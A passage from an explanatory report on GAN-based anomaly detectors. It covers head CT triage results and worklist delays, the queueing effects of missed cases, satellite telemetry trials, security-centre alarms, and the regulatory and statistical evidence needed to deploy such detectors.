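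Lee and colleagues needed labelled emergencies to choose the threshold, so they collected 544 consecutive scans from the Seoul emergency department. They used about half to find the threshold with the highest Youden's index and the other half as an internal test. For external validation, they applied the same model and threshold to 1,795 consecutive emergency patients at a second hospital, in Gangneung. A radiologist had classified 197 of these patients (11%) as emergencies, meaning they needed treatment immediately or soon.

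### Performance at the second hospital

AUROC was 0.87 in Gangneung, compared with 0.85 in the internal test. Sensitivity was 78% and specificity 81%, both slightly higher than in Seoul. The detector caught 153 of the 197 emergencies and raised 305 false alarms among the other 1,598 patients, so its precision was 33%. Of the 1,337 patients without an alarm, 44 were emergencies, or about one in 30.

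These results show that a GAN's threshold can work at another hospital, even though the experiments with unfamiliar scanners gave reason to doubt it. The test included consecutive patients scanned on a variety of CT machines. However, both hospitals are affiliated with the same medical school, and unrelated hospitals might differ more. The sensitivity is also less certain than Lee and colleagues report. Their 95% confidence interval is 74% to 82%, but a standard calculation for 153 detections in 197 cases gives about 71% to 83%.

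The detector did best on the 80 patients who needed immediate treatment, with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.87 overall. If both figures were calculated against the 1,598 non-emergency patients, AUROC for the 117 less urgent emergencies was about 0.82. By disease, AUROC ranged from 0.94 for hydrocephalus (excess fluid in the brain) to 0.86 for bleeding, the most common emergency (128 of 197). It was 0.92 for masses and 0.87 for strokes caused by a blocked vessel.

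Lee and colleagues also tested two lower thresholds, chosen to catch 95% and 100% of the emergencies in the tuning data. The table gives the results in Gangneung. The counts for the lower thresholds were calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Threshold chosen for | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed emergencies | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Youden's index | 78% | 81% | 44 | 305 | 33% |
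| 95% sensitivity | 89% | 63% | About 22 | About 590 | 23% |
| 100% sensitivity | 96% | 47% | About 8 | About 850 | 18% |

The threshold caught every emergency in Seoul but missed about eight in Gangneung. Chance may explain these misses even if the two hospitals' scans were similar, because the tuning data contained only about 41 emergencies. A threshold that just catches all of them equals their lowest score, and a new emergency from the same population has a 1 in 42 chance, or 2.4%, of scoring lower. If the tuning sample happened to include too few low-scoring emergencies, the miss rate could easily be 4%. A hospital that wants a sensitivity of nearly 100% therefore needs many more labelled emergencies than this study had.

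The lowest threshold would also flag 58% of all patients. Compared with the original threshold, it would catch about 36 more emergencies but raise about 540 more false alarms, or 15 for each additional emergency caught. That might be acceptable if an alarm only changed the order in which radiologists read scans, but the order would give them little guidance if most scans were marked urgent.

### The simulated worklist

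To measure the effect on waiting times, Lee and colleagues asked two radiologists, each with at least 14 years' experience, to read all 1,795 Gangneung scans twice. They divided the scans into lists of 23 (one had 24), each representing the work waiting for a radiologist at one time. In the first session, the radiologists read half of the lists in the ordinary order and the other half with triage. At least two weeks later, they swapped the two conditions, so that each scan could be compared with and without triage. Triage moved flagged scans to the front in order of anomaly score and marked them in red, and the radiologists could display a map of the suspected lesion.

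With triage, the median wait before a radiologist opened an emergency scan fell from 422.5 to 70.5 seconds. The median reduction per emergency was 294 seconds, but the typical missed emergency waited 71 seconds longer than it would have without triage. The next table gives average waits. Those for detected emergencies and for other unflagged scans were calculated from the published averages by subtraction.

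| Group | Scans | Average wait without triage | Average wait with triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected emergencies | 153 | 447 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Missed emergencies | 44 | 401 seconds | 445 seconds |
| False alarms | 305 | 343 seconds | 111 seconds |
| Other unflagged scans | 1,293 | 333 seconds | 426 seconds |
| All scans | 1,795 | 346 seconds | 342 seconds |

The last row shows that triage hardly changed the average wait. It mostly moved waiting time from flagged scans to unflagged ones.

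Without triage, emergencies waited 437 seconds on average and other scans only 335. If the order within each list was random, the two averages should have been about equal, and with 197 emergencies, chance is very unlikely to produce such a large difference. Emergencies seem to have come late in the ordinary lists, which would make triage look more helpful than it was. Compared with the overall average wait of 346 seconds, triage saved emergencies about 199 seconds instead of 289 and delayed the ones it missed by about 99 seconds instead of 45.

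The simulation's three outcomes were the wait, the reading time and the time until the report, so they do not show whether the radiologists overlooked more or fewer emergencies. Radiologists spent about three seconds longer on false alarms and slightly less time on non-emergency scans as a whole. Lee and colleagues suggest that the absence of an alarm may have made the radiologists more confident. That would save time on healthy patients but could be dangerous for an emergency the detector missed, although reading times for the 44 misses did not fall significantly.

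### Why reordering delays the misses

Triage delays the emergencies that the detector misses, because radiologists read every flagged scan first, including the false alarms. Suppose a list has 23 scans, each taking 30 seconds to read, and the detector flags 6 of them. In random order, a scan has 11 others ahead of it on average and waits 330 seconds. With triage, a flagged scan has 2.5 others ahead of it on average and waits 75 seconds. An unflagged scan, such as a missed emergency, has all 6 flagged scans ahead of it and, on average, half of the other 16 unflagged ones, so it waits 14 × 30 = 420 seconds, 90 seconds longer than in random order.

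In the simulation, a delay of a minute or two would rarely matter. It becomes more serious when a radiologist has a long backlog. Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms*, a study by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), calculate the average wait of a patient with the target disease as

$$W = s\,W_+ + (1-s)\,W_-$$

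where s is sensitivity, W₊ is the average wait of flagged scans and W₋ that of unflagged ones. For one radiologist and an average reading time T, standard queueing formulas give

$$W_+ = \frac{T}{1-\rho_+} - T \qquad\qquad W_- = \frac{T}{(1-\rho_+)(1-\rho)} - T$$

Here ρ is the share of time the radiologist is busy, and ρ₊ is the share spent on flagged scans. More false alarms raise ρ₊ and lengthen both waits. The formulas assume that scans arrive at random, that reading times vary randomly around the same average, and that the radiologist interrupts an unflagged scan as soon as a flagged one arrives.

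Thompson and colleagues consider a radiologist who is busy 80% of the time and takes 10 minutes per scan, and 10% of whose patients are diseased. Without triage, everyone waits 40 minutes on average. The table applies the formulas to Lee and colleagues' detector and to a typical triage device, whose sensitivity and specificity are the averages Thompson and colleagues found in the clearance summaries of 82 devices.

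| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Wait if detected | Wait if missed | Average wait for diseased patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No triage | – | – | – | – | 40 minutes |
| Typical cleared device | 95% | 89% | 2 minutes | 49 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GAN, usual threshold | 78% | 81% | 2 minutes | 52 minutes | 14 minutes |
| GAN, 100% tuning threshold | 96% | 47% | 8 minutes | 82 minutes | 11 minutes |

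The GAN still shortens the average emergency patient's wait considerably, but more than a fifth of these patients would wait 12 minutes longer than without triage. The lower threshold reduces that share to 4%, but the patients in this smaller group would each wait 42 minutes longer because more than half of all scans go ahead of theirs. A hospital that looked only at the average wait would miss these delays.

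Triage can delay the reports on scans that the detector misses, but a limit on waiting time can partly fix this. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated a supervised triage system with arrival and reporting times from a hospital in Hamburg. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), triage cut the average time until the report from 80 to 36 minutes but raised the longest from 890 to 1,178 minutes. When the system's sensitivity was raised to 95%, the longest time rose to 1,293 minutes. Moving any scan that had waited too long to the front of the list reduced the longest time to 979 minutes and raised the average only to 38.5. The limit would work equally well with a GAN because it doesn't depend on knowing which scans the detector has missed.

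Another option is to run the detector after a radiologist has read the scan, so that a miss by the detector delays nobody. *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (Agarwal, Wood and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies that used supervised detectors this way to look for overlooked bleeding. In the larger study, the detector flagged bleeding on 313 of 5,965 scans despite a radiologist's negative report, and it was right about two of them. Radiologists would therefore have to reread about 157 scans to correct one report. A GAN with more false alarms would probably require more rereading.

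### What the simulation left out

Lee and colleagues point out that their detector analyzes a single scan without access to earlier ones, so it can flag a previously treated stroke as new. It can also flag harmless conditions, such as a fluid-filled cyst, because it was trained only on completely normal scans.

The detector also does not receive the patient's age, so it cannot distinguish shrinkage that is normal in an older brain from shrinkage that signals disease in a young one. The healthy people in the training data averaged 43 years old, while the Gangneung patients averaged 60, so ordinary ageing may have caused some of the 305 false alarms. Lee and colleagues suggest adding clinical information and training on harmless conditions, but the latter would require someone to decide which conditions are harmless.

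The simulation also left out interruptions, differences in the radiologists' experience and the time needed to process each scan. Processing time could be important because the searches run on up to 32 slices. The search in Walluscheck and colleagues' own CT detector took 110 seconds per slice, so 32 slices processed one at a time would take almost an hour. A different program on better hardware could be much faster, but any processing time reduces the time that triage saves.

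### Other reader tests of normal-only detectors

Two other reader tests had encouraging results, but neither used a GAN. *Faster and Better* (Finck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2022) tested a statistical atlas on head CT. The atlas aligns 191 normal scans to a common template and fits a normal distribution to the brightness at each point. In a new scan, it marks points outside the usual range and uses the share of the brain they occupy as the anomaly score. Two thresholds on this score classify patients as normal, inconclusive or pathological.

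Four neuroradiologists read 80 scans with and without this tool, at least four weeks apart. They wrongly classified scans as normal or pathological in 3 of 320 readings with the tool and 11 without it, and their average reporting time fell from 65 to 55 seconds. They missed 17 of 356 individual findings with the tool and 30 without it. The tool made no errors on the 60 scans that it classified, but it called the other 20 inconclusive, and all of these were normal. If a hospital treated inconclusive scans as possible emergencies, the tool's specificity would be 50%.

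This test was also easier than the one in Gangneung. All 80 scans came from one scanner, half of them were abnormal, and Finck and colleagues had set the thresholds on 61 labelled scans from the same machine. Although the detector caught all 40 abnormal scans, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%. Four of the study's authors worked for the software company deepc. The study supports the idea that radiologists can benefit from a detector trained on normal scans, but it provides no evidence about GANs.

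*Deep generative abnormal lesion emphasization validated by nine radiologists* (Hanaoka, Nomura and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that exaggerates whatever makes a chest X-ray unusual. The radiologist then decides whether the unusual feature is disease. The program uses a flow-based model, which converts images to latent codes and back without loss. On 1,000 X-rays, 409 of them from patients with known or suspected lung cancer, the processed images raised the nine radiologists' average sensitivity by 5.6 percentage points and lowered their specificity by 1.9 points.

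Those changes mean about 23 more detections and 11 more false alarms per radiologist in the test. In a screening programme where 5 of every 1,000 people have cancer, the same changes would mean about 0.3 more detections and 19 more false alarms per 1,000 people. The method may therefore suit patients with symptoms better than it suits screening.

Radiologists also took part in a study by Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection*. According to Mahé and colleagues, the radiologists found healthy versions of brain scans more plausible when they came from models that scored better on new measures of reconstruction quality. This is useful for developers, but a plausible reconstruction does not by itself help a radiologist find disease.

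### Comparison with supervised triage

Supervised tools are usually more accurate on the diseases they are trained to detect. Agarwal and colleagues found only 16 studies that had tested a detector on representative patients from a later period or another hospital, and 14 of them used supervised networks. For bleeding on head CT, the pooled sensitivity and specificity from ten studies were both 90%, and the summary AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.86 for bleeding in Gangneung. However, Agarwal and colleagues judged 15 of the 16 studies to be at high risk of bias, and neither of the two that used triage in practice examined the harm from delayed care for patients whose disease the tool missed.

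A tool that detects only bleeding, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would have flagged about 122 of the 197 Gangneung emergencies (62%). That total includes about 115 of the 128 patients with bleeding and perhaps 7 of the other 69 emergencies, flagged by accident. The GAN caught 78% because it can detect more than bleeding, but it also raised roughly twice as many false alarms as the 160 or so expected from the bleeding detector.

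That advantage is smaller against supervised systems that detect many kinds of findings. Lee and colleagues cite a 2018 trial of Titano and colleagues' supervised model for urgent head CT, which alerted doctors to only 50% of critical cases, with a false alarm rate of 21%. The GAN performed better in Gangneung. *Effects of a comprehensive brain computed tomography deep learning model* (Buchlak, Tang and colleagues, 2023) later tested a system that detects 144 findings, with an average AUROC of 0.93. With its help, 32 radiologists raised their average AUROC from 0.73 to 0.79 over 22 groups of findings and read each scan about 26 seconds faster.

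To cover so many findings, the system was trained on 212,484 scans, each labelled by three to eight radiologists, which amounts to at least 637,000 readings. Even so, the final model excluded 48 further findings because performance on them was inadequate. The test scans came from the same radiology group as the training scans, so this was not external validation. A hospital with access to such a system would probably have little reason to choose a GAN for common emergencies. The case for the GAN rests on rare conditions, but Lee and colleagues' "other diseases" group, with an external AUROC of 0.80, contained only four patients.

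Supervised triage is also further along in clinical use. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (2026) describes a comparison in which a tool that detects blocked brain arteries shortened the time from CT to notifying the stroke team by 22 minutes. No comparable measurement exists for the GAN in Gangneung, where the radiologists read the scans long after doctors had treated the patients.

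### No prospective study since 2022

In a prospective study, researchers plan the test in advance, then apply the detector to new patients as they arrive. Searches of PubMed and arXiv in late 2026 found no such study of a GAN-based detector, although a hospital may have run a trial without publishing it. Lee and colleagues called for prospective studies at several centres in 2022. Mahé and colleagues, whose brain imaging review covers work up to December 2025, call for the same and consider the evidence insufficient for routine clinical use.

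Other studies of GANs have used data from several hospitals, but only retrospectively. Walluscheck and colleagues took their CT slices from a public collection with scans from California, Philadelphia and Brazil. An earlier GAN by Simarro and colleagues for brain injuries on CT reached a voxel-level AUROC of 0.749 on data from many European centres, according to Mahé and colleagues. Its healthy training scans came from the same collection as the test scans, so it was not tested on any new site. *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (2026) reports that Patsanis and colleagues did test GANs for prostate cancer on external data, with an average AUROC of about 0.71 on both internal and external data. The result in Gangneung was similarly consistent, but much more accurate.

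## Use in the field and the evidence regulators ask for

Few public records describe GAN-based detectors in daily use. The closest to daily use are from a satellite operator that tried software from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on its own telemetry. Records for hospitals and computer networks seldom include the type of model that raised an alarm, so readers cannot tell whether anyone there relies on a GAN.

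### Trials with satellite engineers

MIT's open-source library of detectors for sensor data, Orion, includes TadGAN. Sintel builds on Orion and adds an interface in which engineers review, label and discuss alarms. *Sintel* (Alnegheimish, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-year collaboration with a communications satellite company. Each of the company's spacecraft produces about 37,000 signals, but setting alarm limits by hand is so laborious that engineers concentrate on a few hundred. They deal with around 20 alarms a day and resolve most within hours.

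Six experts tried the Sintel software on 16 signals covering more than five years. Of 110 events, they judged 58 normal, confirmed 11 as anomalies, added 6 by hand and left the other 35 for further investigation. Some of the normal events were planned manoeuvres, which look odd in the data. The number of misses is less clear, because the experts added only 6 events but the paper's discussion says the software missed 27 of the 110. The missed events included a lunar eclipse, which looked normal in the signal but which the engineers wanted on record.

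*MTV* (2021) reports a larger trial of the same interface, with 55 signals. The software flagged 146 events and the engineers added 45. After 24 hours, 21% of the events were still labeled "investigate" because the engineers could not easily explain them. Many alarms came from missing data, because the software filled gaps by repeating the last valid reading, and the resulting flat line looked like a fault.

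The engineers liked the system, and one said that without it they could monitor only a few signals. But both trials used stored telemetry, so they do not show how many failures the software would catch as they happened. The trials are also weak evidence about GANs, because Sintel included six detectors and Alnegheimish and colleagues attribute the alarms only to "the ML model."

The clearest record of an operator using a named model involves GANF, which, despite its name, is a normalising flow rather than a GAN. It estimates how probable each reading is. *OrionBench* (Alnegheimish, Berti-Equille and Veeramachaneni, 2023) describes a satellite company that asked about GANF after reading a news article. GANF did well on only one of the benchmark's groups of data, but the company got useful results on its own signals. TadGAN and a plain autoencoder each beat ARIMA on 9 of the benchmark's 14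 datasets. An electric utility has also used Sintel to predict failures in wind turbines, mostly with supervised models.

### What the European Space Agency asks of a detector

Operators' needs are better documented than their use of GANs. For *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) worked with the agency's spacecraft engineers to set nine requirements. Two are mandatory. A detector must give a yes-or-no answer and work on data as they arrive. The other seven include using relations among channels, listing the channels an anomaly affects and handling readings at irregular intervals.

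TadGAN meets only some of these requirements. Its threshold gives a yes-or-no answer, but its developers trained a separate model for each signal, so the method could not use relations among channels. MAD-GAN uses them, but it first compresses the sensors' readings into a few combined values, so an engineer would need a further step to find the affected sensor. Both divide the data into windows with a fixed number of readings, which suits evenly spaced data better than raw telemetry.

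The engineers' top priority is to avoid false alarms, which are costly to resolve and discourage operators from using a detector. The benchmark therefore uses F0.5, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\,TP}{1.25\,TP + 0.25\,FN + FP}$$

One false alarm (FP) lowers this score as much as four misses (FN). A hospital looking for brain haemorrhages would probably want the opposite weighting. Kotowski and colleagues count whole events and multiply precision by the share of normal time without an alarm, so that a detector cannot score well by flagging everything. The table shows the best F0.5 in each of their main tests.

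| Test | Best method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, 6 channels | LSTM prediction | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 |
| Mission 1, all 58 monitored channels | LSTM prediction | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.061 |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | Isolation forest | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.949 |
| Mission 2, all 47 monitored channels | Flag readings over 5 standard deviations from the mean | 0.203 | 0.972 | 0.241 |

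Good results on a few channels did not carry over to the full set, where each added channel is another source of false alarms. Even these scores overstate how well the detectors find real anomalies, because they also give credit for flagging planned but unusual events such as manoeuvres and resets. The data contain 690 of these events and only 148 anomalies, so a detector that flagged all 838 and nothing else would have a precision of about 18% for real anomalies. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for TadGAN and leave it to a domain expert to decide which alarms indicate a problem.

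None of the 20 algorithms that Kotowski and colleagues considered was a GAN. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (2026) compares the accuracy and running time of five more methods on the same benchmark, none of them GANs. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) reports an F0.5 of about 0.70 on both missions with another kind of detector, although differences in the test procedure may explain some of the improvement. This detector needs no labels and starts making predictions in the second month of operation.

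Starting detection early matters because, as Si and colleagues point out, systems are most likely to have problems just after a launch or an upgrade, when there is almost no history to learn from. The lack of history is a particular problem for a GAN, which needs enough normal data to train its generator.

### Alarms in security centres

EGBAD, ALAD and GIDS were tested on recorded traffic, so the results do not show what analysts would do with the alarms. Research on other detectors gives some idea. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of and interviews with staff at security operations centres. Many of the alarms that staff called false had a benign trigger, which means the detector had correctly flagged behaviour that was legitimate in that organisation, such as an administrator copying a large database at night.

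A GAN would probably raise many alarms of this kind. If an analyst needs five minutes to dismiss one, 100 false alarms take more than eight hours. At the rates in the earlier network example, a detector with a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 10,000 a day. The analyst also needs local knowledge, such as who was due to copy the database, which more accurate reconstruction would not supply because it isn't in the traffic.

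### What the US device list can show

The US FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* gives each device's name, company, medical field and product code, but not the type of model or how the company trained it. This makes it hard to tell from the list whether any GAN is in clinical use. The list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. FDA warns that it is incomplete and that the public summaries leave out most of what companies may submit.

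Those summaries often lack basic facts. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined 691 devices and found that the summaries gave no study design for 323 of them and no training sample size for more than half. A company could therefore have trained a cleared product only on normal scans without the public record mentioning it.

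The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) states that no authorised device uses generative AI. This does not settle whether any uses a GAN-based detector either, because the sentence closely follows one that the FDA published in 2023, and "generative AI" now usually means systems that write text or create images for a user, not detectors that use a generator internally. A web search in December 2026 found no cleared device described as GAN-based, but a single search is not enough to conclude that none exists.

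### What approval would require

Most AI devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that 1,195 of 1,247 devices (96%) took this route. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of heart imaging, stresses that such clearance does not certify clinical benefit. Lin and colleagues found only six devices with data from randomised trials and three with data on patient outcomes.

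A detector trained only on normal scans may be a poor fit for this route. Many triage devices on the list detect a named condition, such as a blocked artery or bleeding around the brain. A GAN that flags anything unusual has a much broader purpose, so its developer might find no equivalent product and have to apply through the *De Novo* route for new types of device.

The US regulation on radiology triage software, section 892.2080, also requires test results showing that the device triages effectively. The test data must include enough cases from important patient groups and types of imaging equipment to give a confidence interval for each. The head CT simulation in Gangneung is a useful start, but its group of "other diseases" was far too small for a meaningful interval.

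Retraining a detector requires its own evidence. A company can ask the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their likely risks and benefits. The company doesn't have to make a separate submission for each change that stays within the plan. For a GAN-based detector, the plan would have to include testing every new version on labelled anomalies to see whether it misses any.

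An amendment of July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The listed uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's preamble gives water pressure monitoring as an example of such a component but excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A GAN used to detect leaks in a water network could therefore be high-risk, while one used only to detect intruders on an office network would not qualify on this ground.

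Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum. The instructions for use must state the level and how the provider measured it. That could be difficult for a detector like MAD-GAN, whose F1 score on the SWaT water plant depended heavily on its settings.

The same article requires resilience to errors and, where appropriate, measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to deceive the model. The contamination tests on ALAD would not be enough, because they did not involve a deliberate attacker. If a system keeps learning after its sale, the provider must also limit the risk that the system's outputs distort its later training, which could happen if a GAN retrained on everything it had failed to flag.

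IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, sets four integrity levels for functions that operate only when something goes wrong. At level 1, the average chance that the function fails when needed must be below 1 in 10, and each further level is ten times stricter. The standard also prescribes methods of design and verification, so good test results alone would not be enough to meet it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, gives guidance rather than requirements and describes designs in which a conventional system supervises the AI.

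The EU's aviation safety agency published guidance in 2024 on AI that assists or works with people. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate and to show that their data cover those conditions. The developer of a GAN-based detector could do this for normal flight by listing speeds, loads and temperatures. But nobody can list every fault the detector should find, and tests on known faults would not prove that it can find unforeseen ones, which is its main selling point.

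### How many real events a proof requires

If a detector has a true miss rate of p, the chance that it catches all of n independent events is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. To show a miss rate below 1%, a detector must therefore catch about 300 real events without a miss. With one miss it would need about 470 events, and with two about 630. An annex to IEC 61508 applies the same arithmetic to software with a record of past use, where level 2 needs about 300 failure-free demands and level 3 about 3,000.

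A good detector can easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, its chance of catching 299 events in a row is 22%. A developer who expects to pass should therefore plan for a larger sample, although collecting even 300 events can take a long time.

| Setting | Frequency of real events | Needed for 300 events |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency head CT in Gangneung | 197 in 1,795 patients | About 2,700 patients |
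| Cancer screening | 5 in 1,000 people | 60,000 people |
| The two European Space Agency missions | 148 in 17.5 years of operation | About 35 years of operation |
| Plant with one fault a month | 12 a year | 25 years |

The real figure for spacecraft could be higher, because Kotowski and colleagues chose periods with reported anomalies. Hospitals could collect enough emergencies fairly quickly, but the GAN tested in Gangneung would probably fail, because it missed cases even at the lowest threshold.

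The test events must be independent, so one long attack cannot count as thousands of events. A detector that caught all 36 attacks in SWaT's test data could still have a true miss rate of up to 8%. The events must also resemble those that occur in use, so 300 simulated faults are not enough unless they closely match real ones.

### Use beside a conventional alarm

The proof is easier if the GAN only adds to an existing alarm. Suppose a conventional alarm catches 90% of faults and flags 1% of normal items, and a GAN catches 80% and flags 2%. If their errors are independent, the combinations perform as follows.

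| Arrangement | Sensitivity | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional alarm alone | 90% | 1% |
| GAN replaces it | 80% | 2% |
| Either one can raise an alarm | 98% | About 3% |
| Both must agree | 72% | 0.02% |

When either system can raise an alarm, the GAN cannot remove any of the conventional alarm's detections. The developer therefore has to show only that the GAN detects faults the conventional alarm misses, not that the GAN's own miss rate is very low. The GAN's overall sensitivity is a poor guide to this, because if both systems detect the same large, obvious faults, the combination may catch no more than the 90% that the conventional alarm catches alone. The relevant test uses only the faults that the conventional alarm missed, and a handful of confirmed detections among them can be enough to show that the GAN improves coverage.

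If an alarm sounds only when the GAN and the existing detector agree, the GAN can block a correct alarm. Operators may want this arrangement because it reduces unnecessary alarms, but the GAN would then need about as much evidence behind it as one that replaced the existing detector.

False alarms are the main drawback of letting either system raise an alarm, and they are much easier to measure than misses. An operator can run the GAN silently for a few weeks and have engineers check the recorded alarms without acting on them. If it raises no false alarms in 30 days, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about one every ten days, assuming false alarms occur independently. The trial also has to include the changes of load, software and season that tend to cause false alarms.

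Staff can undo the benefit by trusting the system too much. The intended use of one cleared dental product, as reproduced by Innolitics, warns dentists not to use it "in lieu of full patient evaluation." Applied to a GAN, the same rule would require radiologists to read every scan with equal care, whether or not the GAN has flagged it. Changing the order in which scans are read, as in Gangneung, carries more risk than adding an alarm, because a miss then delays the patient.

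The existing alarm system's limits and staffing also have to stay in place when a GAN is added. If the GAN doubled the satellite engineers' daily alarms and most of the new ones were false, the engineers might start dismissing the conventional system's alarms too.
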